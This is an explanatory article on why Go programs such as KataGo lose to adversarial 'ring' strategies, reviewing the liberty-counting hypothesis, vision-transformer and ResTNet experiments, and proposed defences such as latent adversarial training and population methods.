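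A network could use this process to count a group's liberties. Suppose a stone receives the message "three liberties to the east" and has one liberty of its own to the north. It then passes "four liberties" to the west. The count is correct for a chain of stones with two ends. In a ring, the message can return to where it started, and the network then counts the same liberties again. A ring with 5 liberties would seem to have 15 after three circuits. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

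KataGo can make this mistake even though its network receives liberty counts as part of its input. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, Wu suggests that strong networks rely instead on the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, a group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent first has to make a connecting move.

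Wu recommends looking for a similar mistake with eyes, which should be easier to detect. Groups with two eyes are almost always alive, whatever surrounds them, so a network that counted one eye twice would rate the ring as safe with high confidence.

The best evidence for this mechanism is that the misjudgement disappeared when Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded. This shows that the closed loop matters, but not how the network processes it. Researchers who looked into a related liberty-counting problem in early 2023 made little progress. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation at the time, and had no firm view on whether a different type of network would avoid the problem.

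### A Go program without convolutions

Tseng and colleagues tested the convolution hypothesis by training a Go program based on a vision transformer. Transformers use attention, which lets each part of the board draw on information from every other part within a single layer. The network had 16 layers, learned only from self-play and took 563 GPU-days to train.

The program was weaker than a convolutional one with the same amount of search, but the researchers estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. According to the project page *Vision transformer*, it lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening, for which KataGo, unlike this program, had received special training positions.

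The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits, although the adversary plays at a novice's level and had trained only against KataGo. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the program was using 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the program with a ring at that setting.

In one of the adversary's wins, the program completed its own ring on move 248 and captured the group inside on move 255. This should have saved the ring, but the adversary played back into the empty space and built another group there. By move 283 the program could no longer save the ring.

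These results show that convolutions are not necessary for the weakness, but convolutions may still have an effect, since two types of network could make the same error for different reasons. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

### Mixing the two designs

ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, has produced a more encouraging result. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They compared a version with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network of ten convolutional blocks. They trained both on a million games between strong human players.

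The researchers took 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had faced KataGo, and started new games from positions where the ring was already on the board. Each network played 30 games from each position, or 720 in total. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted more accurately which stones would survive, and played better in ordinary games.

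The adversary in this test was fixed, and it had learned its strategy against KataGo. A lower success rate could mean that ResTNet handles rings better in general, or only the kinds this adversary builds. Training a new adversary against ResTNet would help distinguish the two. Retraining made a large difference for the vision transformer, which rarely lost to the original adversary but usually lost to the retrained one. The test also started from 24 prepared positions, which leaves out the stage in which an adversary might discover a different ring.

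KataGo has since adopted transformers. Its developers released the first official version to support them on 29 July 2026, and its main training run began switching self-play to them on 25 August. A transformer is now the run's strongest reliably rated network. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting these networks, so they may improve further.

No one appears to have published a test of KataGo's new transformer networks on cyclic positions. The vision-transformer experiment gives a reason to expect some weakness, but that program had never trained on positions chosen to teach it about rings. KataGo's main run has used such positions, so its transformers may have better training data as well as a new design.

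### Is self-play to blame?

With convolutions ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never explore the strategies that would reveal its mistakes. Both players can misjudge a ring in the same way, so neither exploits the mistake.

The ResTNet experiment complicates this explanation, because its convolutional network learned from human games instead of self-play and still lost most games that began with a ring. This network was much smaller and weaker than KataGo's, so some of its losses may have had other causes. But the result suggests that a network can acquire the weakness from any collection of games in which rings are rare.

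A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that the network's design and its training could reinforce each other. If a network could not recognise rings in general, it might learn to avoid them in the top left corner, then lose to rings in the top right, and forget how to avoid the first kind while learning to avoid the second. The nine-round experiment does not fit this explanation well, because KataGo kept beating the earlier adversaries.

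### The cost of covering every attack

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. The adversary's training averaged 568 GPU-days per round, and KataGo's averaged 31.

If there were 1,000 kinds of ring and each round found and repaired only one, finding all the attacks would take 568,000 GPU-days at these averages, more than ten times the computation used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. Repairing them would add only 31,000. The attacker's task is easier because it needs only one remaining weakness.

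The ratio is specific to this method, in which adversaries learn from whole games against a searching program. In one of the later attacks, making KataGo search four times as much raised the computation needed slightly more than fourfold. A developer could therefore cover more attacks either by finding each one with less computation or by getting the network to learn more from each one.

### Cheaper ways to find attacks

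A player in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* suggested also training KataGo on toroidal Go, where opposite edges of the board join and rings are more common. Self-play would then produce rings without an adversary or positions added by hand. Nobody in the thread reported trying it.

Another possibility is to search for bad positions without training an opponent. MADRID found weaknesses this way in a program that plays simulated football, and Samvelyan contrasts it with the attack on KataGo, which required reinforcement learning and a compute-intensive tree search. But MADRID relies on reference policies, so a Go version would need a program that evaluates rings correctly, and most of the obvious candidates have the same weakness as KataGo.

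Tseng and colleagues also propose latent adversarial training, which researchers have tried on image and language models. It skips the search for a real attack and disturbs the numbers inside the network instead. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's internal description of position $x$, and $g_\theta$ is the part of the network that turns this description into a prediction, training aims for

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta)\big),$$

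where $\mathcal L$ is the prediction error and $\delta$ is a limited disturbance. A few gradient steps can find a harmful $\delta$, so each attack needs far less computation than training an adversary through thousands of games.

Whether this would help with rings is uncertain. If the network's internal description doesn't distinguish a ring from an ordinary chain, disturbing that description may not reproduce the error. A disturbance may also correspond to no possible position, in which case training the network to resist it would be wasted effort.

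In relaxed adversarial training, a related proposal, the adversary describes a class of situations in which the program would fail, without constructing an exact example. In Go, such a description might be "a ring with few liberties around a living group". Tseng and colleagues left both methods to future work.

### Other opponents and continual updates

Population methods such as PSRO and equilibrium methods such as DeepNash might discover cyclic attacks during ordinary training and remove the weakness before release. Tseng and colleagues suggested both for Go but did not test them. DeepNash has worked in Stratego, whose game tree is about $10^{175}$ times as large as Go's, so Go's size is not an obvious obstacle.

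But a program can only learn about rings from a population if some member of that population learns to build them, and human players later used strategies against AlphaStar that its league had not found. Aiming for an equilibrium also doesn't ensure that the network will generalise from one kind of ring to another. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned from games against a series of adversaries, which is part of the population approach, but it always played the latest one instead of a calculated mixture of them all.

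The last proposal is to let the program change while people use it. A program that learned from its losses, or detected that someone was probing it, would be a harder target than the frozen networks in these experiments. Tseng and colleagues did not test this either.

Updating the program after each new attack could work well against repeated attacks. Learning to stop a known attack takes relatively little compute, and the defender wouldn't have to find every attack in advance. However, the program would still lose the first games against each new attack, and copies that people had already downloaded would remain vulnerable until their owners updated them.
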